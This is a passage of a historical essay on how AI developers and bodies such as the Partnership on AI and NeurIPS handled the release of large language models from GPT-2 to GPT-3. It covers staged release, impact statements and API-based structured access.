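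If the best detector is a program that writes badly, a developer can publish the detector and keep the generator. That would remove much of Zellers's third reason. But the two experiments differed. OpenAI used general web text and had far more machine-written samples than the 5,000 articles the Grover team gave its detectors. RoBERTa was also an improvement on the BERT that Grover had beaten. Neither group tested the other's best detector under its own conditions, so the results do not settle which kind is better. They show that a defender can sometimes detect machine-written text without the generator's weights, if someone supplies enough of its output.

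OpenAI did not act on this possibility, and in November it published its detector together with the full GPT-2.

### Hugging Face keeps back a chatbot model

In May 2019, Hugging Face released a demonstration of a chatbot built on GPT-2, and Clément Delangue, one of its founders, published an ethical analysis of the release at the same time. According to Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019), the company limited what it released, explained how people could misuse the system, and suggested ways to recognise misleading chatbots built by others. Solaiman and colleagues add that the company taught readers about the limitations of chatbots.

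OpenAI described the withheld item as "the large GPT-2 model", while its later report refers more vaguely to some of Hugging Face's internal language models. Neither account includes a date or a condition for publishing it. OpenAI called this a staged release, but publishing a small model and keeping a large one indefinitely is only the first stage. OpenAI had done the same in February, before it had a plan for the later stages.

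Hugging Face had built a writing assistant on OpenAI's published GPT-2 weights and adapted the smallest version to run on iPhones, so it had an interest in staying on good terms with OpenAI. But its business was to help people share models, and holding one back went against that. Hugging Face later made restricted sharing a feature of its website. Delangue told TIME that developers could use the site to share a model with only some people, for example for research. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* rejects an "all-or-nothing" view of open releases, because a model's effects depend on where and how people use it.

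### AI21 matches the size already public

AI21 Labs, a start-up in Tel Aviv, announced its text generator HAIM in August 2019. The company then had 20 people and had raised $9.5 million, according to Synced (2019). A user wrote the beginning and end of a passage, and HAIM filled in the middle. CTech's journalists used HAIM on AI21's website to produce a paragraph, which appears in *"Understanding language is the next big challenge for AI," says Amnon Shashua*. Yoav Shoham, a co-founder, told ISRAEL21c that HAIM was a technology demonstration, "a way of flexing our muscles", and not a product.

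AI21 limited the demonstration to a version with 345 million parameters. The reason OpenAI quotes is that this version was "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". AI21 had adopted a rule of releasing nothing bigger than what others had already released. The rule makes some sense, because another model probably adds little danger if a similar one is already public, and a small company can follow it without an expensive assessment of its own model's risks.

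The limit depends entirely on the least cautious developer. Synced reported on HAIM on 16 August. Four days later OpenAI published the 774M version of GPT-2, and two days after that the Brown students published a model with 1.5 billion parameters. By AI21's reasoning, it could have released a model more than four times as large within a week. There is no sign that it released a bigger HAIM. Its next well-known model, Jurassic-1, appeared two years later on a developer platform, which Globes' *Shashua's A121 Labs launches NLP model to rival GPT-3* describes as a website and an API.

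AI21 seems to have offered HAIM through its website, so it may never have planned to release the weights of any version. In that case, the size limit affected the quality of the text in the public demonstration, and AI21 gave up even less than the size suggests. In the quoted reason, AI21 acknowledges GPT-2 and Grover as points of comparison but doesn't mention misuse.

### Salesforce publishes everything and explains why

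Salesforce, a large seller of business software, published CTRL in September 2019. It had 1.63 billion parameters, slightly more than the full GPT-2, and was the largest language model that anyone had released publicly. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) explain in *CTRL* that each piece of training text began with a control code for its source or subject, so the model learned to predict text given its code. A user could then steer the output by choosing a code such as "Horror", or "Reviews" with a rating.

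CTRL could also take a web address as a code. The researchers invented a CNN address about an American president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. For 2014 the model wrote about Barack Obama and David Cameron, and for 2018 about Donald Trump and Theresa May. For September 2007 it named George W. Bush and Tony Blair, although Blair had left office that June. Zellers had argued in July that generators were fairly harmless because attackers could not control them well enough. CTRL was a step towards such control, and Salesforce released every trained version.

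In the paper's ethics section, titled "CTRL-ALT-DEL", Keskar and colleagues defend openness as a principle of science. They write that self-imposed moratoriums have a poor record of governing technologies with many uses, and say that they chose a different course. They do not name OpenAI at this point, but GPT-2 was the obvious example of a developer holding back its own work. Their argument is incomplete, because a moratorium may fail to control a technology and still delay some harm, and the failure of moratoriums elsewhere does not make immediate publication safe.

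Salesforce took several precautions instead of withholding its model, CTRL. Before the release, the team imagined how people might misuse it, deliberately focusing on what was possible rather than what was likely. It asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the plan, an early trial of that organisation's work on publication norms. According to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, outside members of the company's ethics council also advised the team. The download page included some of the questions the researchers had discussed before deciding, and a code of conduct that they admitted had no legal force. The team also asked users there to email them about how they were using CTRL.

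This was more preparation than OpenAI had described in February, and Salesforce consulted outsiders before it published. But nothing in the process limited what users could do with the model afterwards, and a spammer was unlikely to email Salesforce about how they were using it. Keskar and colleagues also did not say what answer from the reviewers would have persuaded them to withhold the model, so it is hard to tell whether the decision had already been made. OpenAI likewise did not say what findings from the studies before its final release would have persuaded it to hold the model back.

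Lav Varshney, Nitish Keskar and Richard Socher of Salesforce wrote a companion paper, *Pretrained AI Models* (2019). OpenAI summarised it as emphasising the role of users and of feedback about how they use models. Salesforce later published a detector for machine-written text, a project begun by Bryan McCann, one of CTRL's main developers.

### What the others took from OpenAI

Crootof, a law professor, wrote in October 2019 that OpenAI had already influenced others as a "norm entrepreneur", and listed Hugging Face, Grover and AI21 among her examples. She thanked Miles Brundage and Jack Clark of OpenAI for conversations that informed the article, and OpenAI thanked her, Delangue, Zellers and Varshney for comments on its report. Caution was spreading among people who knew one another, so these cases are weak evidence about developers outside that circle. Of the four, only the Grover team is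 on record as crediting OpenAI's release policy for its decision.

A developer can also adopt OpenAI's language without its practice, by discussing fake news and publishing an ethics statement while releasing its model in full. In June DeepMind discussed GPT-2 and the importance of publication norms in a post about its research. OpenAI included the post in its timeline but did not mention any model that DeepMind had held back. Solaiman and colleagues included Salesforce in their list of cautious developers, although it had published everything.

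In the table below, "practice" means withholding a model or restricting who could have it, and "language" means publicly discussing misuse or responsibility in connection with the release.

| Developer | Held back, and for how long | Copied practice | Copied language | Credit to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover team | 1.5B weights, except for approved researchers; under four months | Yes, mainly the sharing with selected researchers | Yes, but to argue for release | Yes, as partial inspiration |
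| Hugging Face | A larger chatbot model; no end date given | Yes, the first step of a staged release | Yes, an ethical analysis | Reported by OpenAI and Crootof |
| AI21 Labs | Anything above 345M; no end date given | In part, as a limit on a demonstration | Little, since its stated reason was size | GPT-2 named as a yardstick, with Grover |
| Salesforce | None of its trained CTRL models | No | Yes, with outside review and a code of conduct | None for the policy, which it declined to follow |

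## The Partnership on AI tries to write a shared norm, 2019 to 2021

EFF, Ryan Lowe and Rowan Zellers disagreed about GPT-2, but all three wanted the field to agree on how to handle risky research instead of leaving it to one laboratory. The Partnership on AI, which describes itself as a non-profit community of academic, civil society, industry and media organisations, tried to write such an agreement. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and OpenAI joined later. Its members therefore included most of the companies that could afford to train a large language model. It could hold meetings and publish advice, but it had no power over its members, and its main paper on the subject carried a note that the paper did not represent any particular member's views.

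### A mock review panel

In early March 2019, a few weeks after the GPT-2 announcement, the Partnership and OpenAI hosted a dinner where guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. The company had made a breakthrough that people might misuse, and the panel had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model. Some groups considered a system that generated video, others a program that found security flaws in software, and others models for conversation and reading comprehension. One of the Partnership's working groups later repeated the exercise.

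Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, listed the considerations that came up most often. A panel should estimate how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources misuse would take, what people would lose if publication were late, and how soon another laboratory would publish something similar. A company acting alone could probably delay a result by only a few months or years, so the value of withholding it depended on what defenders could do in that time. Many guests thought a team could prevent misuse more easily while designing a project than after finishing it, when the team had already spent the money and built a risky model.

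OpenAI had left most of these questions open in February. The guests had an easier task, since they had no real rivals or reporters to deal with. But several mentioned that news of a large project might leak and force a company to decide before it was ready.

After the dinner, the organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. One group thought openness was best in almost all cases, another thought a review before publication might be useful, and a third thought researchers should share risky work within trusted groups. The consensus was that if the field did restrict research, everyone should follow the same norms and review process. This agreement was limited, because even a researcher who opposed all restrictions could accept it, and the three groups would presumably have wanted different rules.

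### A menu of release options

The Partnership and OpenAI began a longer project on publication norms in June 2019. Two contributors to it, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, argued that a choice between releasing and not releasing was too crude. A developer also chooses what to release, to whom and when. The Partnership on AI put a similar menu on its project page. These are the main options for timing:

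| Method | When the developer publishes |
|---|---|
| Delayed release | Once it is satisfied that measures against harm are in place |
| Timed release | On a date it announces in advance |
| Staged release | In steps, with weaker versions first |
| Evented release | When something happens elsewhere, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work |
| Periodic evaluation | No fixed date, but it reconsiders at set intervals |

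In February 2019, OpenAI promised to discuss its strategy again after six months, which was close to a periodic evaluation. Hugh Zhang had asked it for a timed release instead.

Ovadya and Whittlestone also distinguished the ways research can help someone do harm. It may supply a finished tool, provide material such as a trained model that a skilled person can adapt, or draw attention to an idea. The remedies can conflict, since public alarm may push platforms to build defences but also alerts potential abusers to what is possible.

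The two authors wanted regular workshops at major conferences and funding for services that researchers could share, including one to vet people who asked for sensitive models. Researchers were doing this vetting themselves, often by searching for applicants' names on Google, and Zellers had complained about the burden of doing it for Grover. The authors thought better procedures might even make research more open, since some organisations were withholding results entirely because they had no safe way to share them.

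The paper's main weakness as a proposal is that it recommends no particular approach, and does not say which models call for a staged release and which for immediate publication. It also describes a "defector problem", in which some researchers agree to hold back and others gain an advantage by publishing, but offers no solution beyond the hope that slower spread will still reduce harm. A second paper, *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), traces the disagreement to beliefs about the size of the risks, the effectiveness of restrictions, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. This describes the GPT-2 dispute well, because the case for practising on a fairly harmless model depends mostly on the last of these beliefs. But the paper leaves open who should make release decisions and who should pay for the process.

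The Partnership's project page lists ways uncoordinated caution could fail. A company might delay a system to work on safeguards while a competitor used the time to launch its own. A student might rebuild a partly published system and release it, much as the Brown students had done. A conference might reject a paper because its authors had responsibly withheld their data. A company might also cite safety to protect its intellectual property.

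Two of the page's suggestions would help with the smaller problems but would not stop the competitor from launching. Researchers who postponed a paper could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text, to prove later that they had already written it, so they would not lose credit by waiting. A pool of experts bound by non-disclosure agreements could advise on difficult cases.

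### Norms that only some people follow

Crootof, a legal scholar, argued for shared norms in October 2019. OpenAI had concentrated on deliberate misuse and bias, and she wanted researchers to consider accidents and slower damage to social institutions as well. She thought they should ask who would be harmed and for how long, whether the victims could trace the harm to its source and get redress, and what society would lose if the work stayed unpublished. She suggested that governments and charities could require a thorough risk assessment as a condition of funding.

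She also answered the objection that companies would use safety as a pretext. She argued that a developer can explain what a system does and why it is being withheld without publishing everything, and that other researchers can then criticise reasons that don't "pass the laugh test". This assumes that outsiders can judge the developer's account of what the system can do, and EFF had complained that they could not do so with GPT-2.

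Crootof conceded that all norms "enjoy only limited compliance", but thought it would still be an advance if researchers routinely considered the risks of their work. Each researcher who does so does some good, whatever the others do. Limited compliance is much less useful for a norm about withholding weights, because a single laboratory can undo it by publishing a comparable model.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

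A norm of withholding research is useful only if publication would help attackers more than defenders. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a way to compare the two effects. For both groups, they asked who could use a result but not produce it themselves. Defenders also need an effective defence to exist and to reach the people at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. AI can imitate people, so its misuse often exploits social habits that are hard to change. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and a software update cannot stop people from recognising one another by voice. The defenders are also often large companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and could discover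 much of the knowledge themselves, so they need publication less. Detectors can also help attackers. The Grover team had found that when it used its detector to filter out the fakes it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

The paper also shows how easily people could borrow the language of computer security to defend publication. Richard Socher of Salesforce first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released CTRL in full, he defended publication from nearly the opposite premise, writing that such models did carry dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them to guard against misuse.

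The framework's weakness is that it identifies what to estimate but supplies no estimates. Shevlane and Dafoe called their analysis preliminary and deliberately left out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories. So even if publishing a model would reduce security, their argument alone does not show that the developer should withhold it.

### NeurIPS asks authors about harm

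In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced the first requirement to reach a large part of the field. Authors had to include a section on the broader impact of their work, covering both good and bad consequences for society. The organisers argued that the field's growing influence obliged researchers to think about "potential nefarious uses" as well as benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. Of the 13 papers the advisers received, the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or removed problematic data.

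In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues examined all 1,898 accepted papers they could obtain. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively declined to include one, which the rules allowed for very theoretical work. Authors used words for "positive" more often than words for "negative", though the researchers called this a crude measure. They also cited a survey in which just under half the authors had spent less than an hour on the statement. Authors had little reason to spend longer, because the conference set no quality standard and a frank account of the dangers could only make a paper look worse.

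The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, ran to 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, which shows that the requirement gave willing authors room for serious work. But OpenAI had been offering GPT-3 through its API since June, so the conference in December had no part in deciding how people would get access to the model.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explained that authors had asked for more guidance and more flexibility. The checklist also covered topics such as reproducibility and the limits of a study. Authors could discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper, and answering "no" to a question was not grounds for rejection. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight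 pages to nine. Ashurst and colleagues pointed out that authors could spend the extra page on something else.

The ethics review continued on a larger scale. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions and that the organisers rejected one on ethical grounds. The organisers wanted the process to be "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers were inconsistent about which papers they flagged. In a separate experiment, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. Reviewers for one committee flagged 23 and those for the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both.

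A better review process would have made little difference in a case like GPT-2. A conference decides which papers to accept, but it can't stop a company from putting a model on its own website. OpenAI had also published the GPT-2 paper on its own website.

The requirement has lasted, however, and NeurIPS (2026) was still recruiting ethics reviewers in May 2026. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language research, comes a little closer to addressing the release of model weights. Its checklist suggests that authors cite work on reducing risk, and gives the gated release of models as an example.

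### The white paper of May 2021

Meanwhile, the Partnership's project had also moved towards papers and peer review. In May 2020 it held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The institute's resulting *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommended impact statements, extra pages for them, a network of peers and reforms to peer review. It also considered the worry that strict norms might create a "black market" for AI research. That December the Partnership held a workshop at NeurIPS on the broader impact of AI research.

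The Partnership on AI published the project's main result, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, on 6 May 2021. The paper makes six recommendations to three audiences.

| Audience | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more in papers: the contribution and its purpose, possible consequences, and the computing power used |
| Individual researchers | 2. Make talking about consequences a normal part of research |
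| Research leaders | 3. Review consequences earlier, including when a team is first forming its ideas |
| Research leaders | 4. Commend researchers who point out negative consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors have considered consequences |
| Conferences and journals | 6. Set up a separate review, with experts from several fields, for papers that may be too risky to publish in full |

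The white paper mentions GPT-2's staged release as a recent pilot. It lists staged release under its sixth recommendation as one way to publish a risky paper, along with removing sensitive parts and giving code only to vetted people, and later adds that such measures should be rare. It does not discuss how long each stage should last, what a developer should test between stages, or which results should stop the next release, all questions OpenAI had faced in 2019. The Partnership's project page is far more useful to a developer with a finished model.

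The white paper also left product deployment to later work, though it noted that the line between publishing AI research and launching a product was often unclear. OpenAI was by then running GPT-3 as a commercial service, so this exclusion left out the most important release decision of the previous year.

The Partnership had sensible reasons for the narrower scope. It had found wide disagreement about when to withhold research, and it chose to start with the groups that had been most active in its meetings. Almost anyone could agree to hold a seminar on a project's consequences, whatever they thought of OpenAI. But the recommendations were easier to agree on partly because they required so little of a company deciding whether to publish its weights.

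The white paper acknowledged that its advice could go wrong. Extra reviews would take time from researchers and overworked peer reviewers, and badly designed ones would become a box-ticking exercise that people resented. Researchers who feared rejection might hide the most serious risks, so the white paper advised reviewers not to judge a paper's danger only by the risks it disclosed. Companies might discuss minor problems to distract from those in their main business. Researchers might also play down their results, because the white paper asked for more reflection on more important ones. A published list of misuses could serve as a guide for criminals, and a completed review might convince everyone that no other dangers existed.

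The white paper was less helpful in addressing the suspicion that had followed OpenAI since February 2019. It acknowledged that a company with a real safety concern is hard to tell from one that is protecting valuable technology, but it offered no test. It suggested that the field consider an advisory body like the American board that advises on dangerous biological research. That board once recommended removing parts of a study, then changed its mind after seeing a revised version, so it is unclear whether anyone would have followed the original advice.

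### What became of the project

No developer is known to have withheld, delayed or restricted a model because of the Partnership's work. Salesforce consulted the Partnership's experts about CTRL and then published every trained version. The Grover team partly followed OpenAI's example, and a researcher at MIRI persuaded Connor Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2. Both decisions came well before the white paper. A company may have changed its plans without saying so, because companies rarely publish details of their internal reviews, as the Partnership noted.

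The project's influence is easier to trace at conferences. Beygelzimer and colleagues wrote that they had listened to views expressed at the 2020 workshop before designing the NeurIPS checklist. They announced the checklist in March 2021, six weeks before the white paper, which recommended it as a model for other researchers.

The Partnership returned to the release of models in October 2023 with its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance*. The guidance recommends that developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, begin with staged releases and restricted access until they have demonstrated adequate safeguards. This is much closer to what OpenAI did with GPT-2 than anything in the six recommendations of 2021. It also sets a condition for widening access, which OpenAI did not do in 2019. But the Partnership still had no way to make members comply.

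The guidance also covers models that anyone can download. In the online version, the Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance*, developers select the type of model and the intended type of release, and those planning a gradual rollout return at each stage for new advice. In November 2024 the Partnership followed this with *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, three checklists for frontier models with restricted access, frontier models that stay inside the company, and less advanced models with open access. The advice now varied with the kind of release a developer intended, so companies with opposite policies on publishing weights could all use it without changing those policies.

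## GPT-3 and the move from staged weights to paid access, 2019 to 2021

In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that staged release, combined with sharing models with selected partners, was "likely to be a key foundation of responsible publication in AI". Between that month and April 2020, four large companies announced six notable language models, five of them bigger than the full GPT-2. None of the companies released the weights in stages. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights on its own servers instead of releasing them in stages, and from June 2020 it offered access through an API that it planned to charge for.

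### Six models from four companies

| Model | Announced | Largest version | What the developer released | Status of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's GPT-2 8B, also called Megatron-LM | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Training code | Withheld, no reason given |
| Google's T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Weights, code and training data | Published without comment on misuse |
| Microsoft's DialoGPT | November 2019 | 762 million | Weights and training code | Published, but Microsoft withheld the program for generating replies, for safety |
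| Google's Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | A paper and sample conversations | Withheld for safety |
| Microsoft's Turing-NLG | February 2020 | 17 billion | A private demonstration for a few academics | Withheld, no reason given |
| Facebook's BlenderBot | April 2020 | 9.4 billion | Weights, code and evaluation set-up | Published, with an argument for openness |

NVIDIA, which makes the processors on which many developers train their models, announced its own model in a post about the speed of its hardware. Exxact, a computer vendor, published *Megatron Unleashed* (2019) on 13 August, a week before OpenAI published the 774M version of GPT-2. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* explains that the company split the model across eight processors, because it did not fit on one, and ran 64 such groups side by side. By early September NVIDIA had also trained on a larger collection of text that included the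 Grover team's news articles and OpenWebText, which the Brown students had published two weeks earlier.

NVIDIA published the code so that others could reproduce and extend the work, but did not explain why it withheld the weights. Cottier (2022), in *Publication decisions for large language models, and their impacts*, follows Shevlane's dissertation in offering a commercial explanation. Releasing the code would encourage people to train language models on NVIDIA's processors, whereas releasing the trained model would let some of them avoid training their own.

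Microsoft also said little about why it kept Turing-NLG private. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* calls the model "the largest model ever published", although only a small group of academics could try it, in a private demonstration. The company hoped to use it in Office and in digital assistants. The Register's *Meet Clippy 9000* (2020) reported that Microsoft planned no further papers and would not discuss its future plans, and that outsiders could hardly check the test scores. VentureBeat compared the private demonstration to the early handling of GPT-2 and Meena, though OpenAI and Google had cited safety and Microsoft had not. Microsoft did use the language of safety later, in an undated description of a programme that gives academics a private preview of its Turing models. It presents the programme as a responsible way to share them.

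Google published T5 while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, a model about a seventh the size. The T5 paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), justified the release by arguing that trained models are most useful to people with little data of their own. Roberts and Raffel added in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* (2020) that they wanted others to reproduce and extend the results. They mentioned GPT-2's realistic prose, but only as the source of "creative applications" such as a text-based adventure game.

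Google had trained T5 mainly to fill gaps in text, so it was not a direct successor to GPT-2. After fine-tuning, the largest version gave exact answers to 34.5% of the questions in a test where GPT-2 had scored 4.1%. With different fine-tuning, it could write a passage of a requested length. Roberts and Raffel thought the results quite realistic, though their longest sample, about peanut butter sandwiches, turns into a muddled recipe. T5 would have been less convenient than GPT-2 for writing propaganda, which may be why its release caused so little argument.

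Google was more careful with Meena, a chatbot trained on 341 GB of social media conversations. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* that Google would not offer a public demonstration yet because of difficulties with safety and bias. Google was still assessing the risks and benefits of publishing the weights, and they said it might do so "in the coming months". OpenAI had taken a similar position in February 2019, also without setting a date.

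Three months later Facebook published BlenderBot, a chatbot 3.6 times as large as Google's Meena. Facebook AI's *A state-of-the-art open source chatbot* (2020) argues that researchers can't understand what models can do unless the models are released. Facebook's own comparison of the two chatbots was limited because it could not run Meena. It showed evaluators conversations with BlenderBot alongside some of the roughly 100 Meena conversations that Google had published, and 75% said they would rather have a long conversation with BlenderBot. Facebook could not test how the two chatbots handled the same new questions. It acknowledged that it was still working on filters for harmful language, so it had published BlenderBot despite seeing some of the same problems as Google.

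Microsoft published DialoGPT's weights in three sizes, the same three in which OpenAI had by then published GPT-2. It withheld the decoder, the separate program that chooses each word using the probabilities the weights supply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) wrote in *DIALOGPT* that they could not release their decoder because the model's replies were occasionally toxic.

A decoder is easy to write, and one by Hugging Face took about ten lines. In January 2020 Microsoft began listing other people's decoders on its download page. Microsoft's *DialoGPT* (2019) states that "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user", and the download page disclaims responsibility for what other people's programs generate. Withholding the decoder therefore did little to prevent toxic replies, and mostly meant that Microsoft had not supplied the last piece of any program that produced them.

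With both chatbots, the developers seem to have worried mainly about what the model might say to an ordinary user, whereas OpenAI had worried about what malicious people would do with GPT-2. None of the six announcements mentions OpenAI's staged release. Some of the researchers may have had it in mind, but by early 2020 there was little sign that large companies were adopting staged release as a norm.

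### GPT-3 becomes a product

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The largest version has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could often do a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. In one of the paper's experiments, people tried to tell whether short news articles were written by a person or by the largest version. They were right about 52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. The case for caution based on the credibility of machine-written news was therefore stronger than it had been in 2019.

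OpenAI had trained eight sizes of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, so it could have repeated the staged release, but it published none of them. On 11 June 2020 it announced its API, which Vanian's *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (2020) identified as the organisation's first commercial product. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld for fear of misuse. The service began as a private trial, free for two months.

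OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models:

- The revenue would help to pay for its research, including its work on safety and policy.
- The models were so expensive to run, and took so much expertise, that only larger companies could have used the weights. An API would bring the technology to smaller ones.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily. It could not predict every use, and it could not adjust access to a model that people had already downloaded.

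The cost of the hardware needed to run GPT-3 was an obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the usual size for running such a model, the largest version needs 350 GB of memory for its weights alone. The processors on which Microsoft trained Turing-NLG held at most 32 GB each, so a user would have needed at least 11 of them. The full GPT-2 needs about 3 GB and fits on a good home computer.

This complicates the argument from misuse. Few spammers could have run GPT-3 at home, so publishing the weights would at first have helped mainly governments and large companies. But a single company with the weights could have run the model for thousands of anonymous customers, and OpenAI could not have stopped it.

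### Deciding who could use it

By September 2020 OpenAI had drawn up a review process for applications built on GPT-3. A customer could experiment during the trial, but needed approval before offering a product to the public. OpenAI asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, deception, radicalisation, astroturfing or spam.

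The reviewers paid particular attention to how open-ended an application was. A website where anyone can generate unlimited text from any prompt is easy to misuse, and Talk to Transformer had offered GPT-2 much like this. OpenAI preferred applications that limited the length or subject of the text, filtered it, or had a person check it. In 2019 it could ask people who downloaded GPT-2 to use it responsibly, but had no practical way to enforce this.

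OpenAI also started a programme for academics. Its first partners included the Middlebury Institute, which had tested GPT-2 on extremist propaganda, and the two institutions behind Grover. There were tens of thousands of applicants, but very few researchers could take part at first, and OpenAI gave priority to work on fairness and representation. Researchers who wanted to study other weaknesses might therefore have waited a long time.

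On 22 September 2020 OpenAI announced that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products and services, while other customers would keep their access through the API (OpenAI, 2020). The licence did not contradict OpenAI's safety policy, because Microsoft was an identifiable company with a reputation to lose and was unlikely to spread mass disinformation. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest commercial partner, and it obtained wider rights than a university that wanted to examine the model.

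OpenAI ended the waiting list for its API in November 2021, 17 months after launch. New customers could then sign up without an invitation, but OpenAI still kept the weights private.

### How an API differs from a staged release

A developer cannot undo any step of a staged release. If evidence of serious misuse appears after the third step, the developer can cancel the fourth, but everyone who has the first three versions keeps them. If nothing goes wrong, the developer eventually releases the full weights to the public.

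With an API, the developer keeps the model and widens access gradually, admitting more users when it is satisfied with how things are going. It can close a spammer's account or stop supporting a category of applications that proves harmful.

| | Staged release of GPT-2 | API access to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI increased over time | The size of the published model | The number of users |
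| Who could run the model | Anyone with a suitable computer | Approved users, then anyone who signed up and met OpenAI's terms |
| What outsiders could study | The weights and the model's behaviour, including after private fine-tuning | The model's responses, through the functions OpenAI offered |
| How OpenAI could look for misuse | Mostly in public forums and through partners | In the requests sent to its own servers |
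| What OpenAI could revoke | Nothing it had published | A user's access or a type of use |
| Whether the weights were due to appear | Yes, unless the findings changed the plan | No |

The API made misuse much easier to detect. OpenAI had relied largely on public forums to find misuse of GPT-2, but with GPT-3 it could examine users' prompts. It would still miss some abuse, since a request for a persuasive article about immigration might come from a student or a propagandist. It also could not retract text that a banned user had already posted.

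OpenAI also needed less evidence before making decisions about the API, because it could reverse them. Studies have to come before a staged release because any mistake in the release is permanent. With an API, OpenAI might be able to correct a mistake as soon as somebody noticed it, so it was reasonable to offer a more capable model sooner, provided that the company looked for problems and acted on them.

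Outside researchers were worse off because they could not inspect GPT-3's parameters, although they could test it with their own prompts, which they could not do with the full GPT-2 before November 2019. Rowan Zellers had rejected a similar arrangement for Grover because his team needed the weights to turn the model into a detector. OpenAI let some users train GPT-3 further on their own examples, but only on the company's servers. It also wrote that it was constantly upgrading the technology. Upgrades suit customers, but a researcher who repeats an experiment after one may get a different result and be unable to tell why.

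Outsiders also could not check OpenAI's reports of misuse, because only OpenAI could see all the requests. In 2019 anyone could at least search the forums OpenAI searched. The EFF had complained that year that no single organisation could judge the ethics of its own research objectively. Under the API, OpenAI judged its customers' conduct as well.

### Structured access

Shevlane later proposed "structured access" as a general name for arrangements like this. *Structured access* (2022) defines it as "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system, in place of open distribution. The purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while still letting people use the safe ones. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it.

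DialoGPT shows why a developer has to both restrict how a model is used and prevent users from getting around the restrictions. Microsoft withheld the model's decoder, but users had the weights and could write a decoder themselves. Shevlane argues that cloud services are better suited to structured access than software on the user's own computer, because the developer keeps control of the system. GPT-3 met his conditions fairly well, although a user could still have tried to imitate the model by training another one on its answers.

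*Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the same work, links the problem to the trend towards large models with a broad range of capabilities. A developer who can only publish such a model or keep it secret has to make one decision about all its uses, from correcting grammar to writing propaganda. An API lets the developer allow some uses and refuse others. The Partnership on AI's white paper left product deployment for later, so it had little guidance for a company in OpenAI's position.

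Structured access does not control knowledge of how to build a system. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training in a paper, which may have helped its main competitors more than the weights would have. A summary of Cottier's research by Rethink Priorities reports that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model. They seem not to have realized how useful such models were and how predictably they improved with size, which the paper showed. The API therefore protected OpenAI's own model but did much less to stop well-funded rivals from building similar ones.

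### Caution or commerce

One can see the API as a better version of the caution OpenAI showed with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei had helped write a 2018 report on malicious use that suggested central access licensing, so OpenAI did not invent the safety argument to sell a product. OpenAI was also making the argument about misuse before critics could respond, since VentureBeat quoted it on the day of the launch. Middlebury's continued involvement suggests that people at OpenAI wanted to carry on the research they had begun with GPT-2.

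OpenAI gave the same account in a later comment to a US government agency, writing that GPT-3 had "again" presented the question of how to release a model and that the API was its answer. OpenAI has an interest in how this history is told, but its account fits what it wrote in 2020. The move to an API also corrected the worst flaw of the staged release, which was that OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once it had released them.

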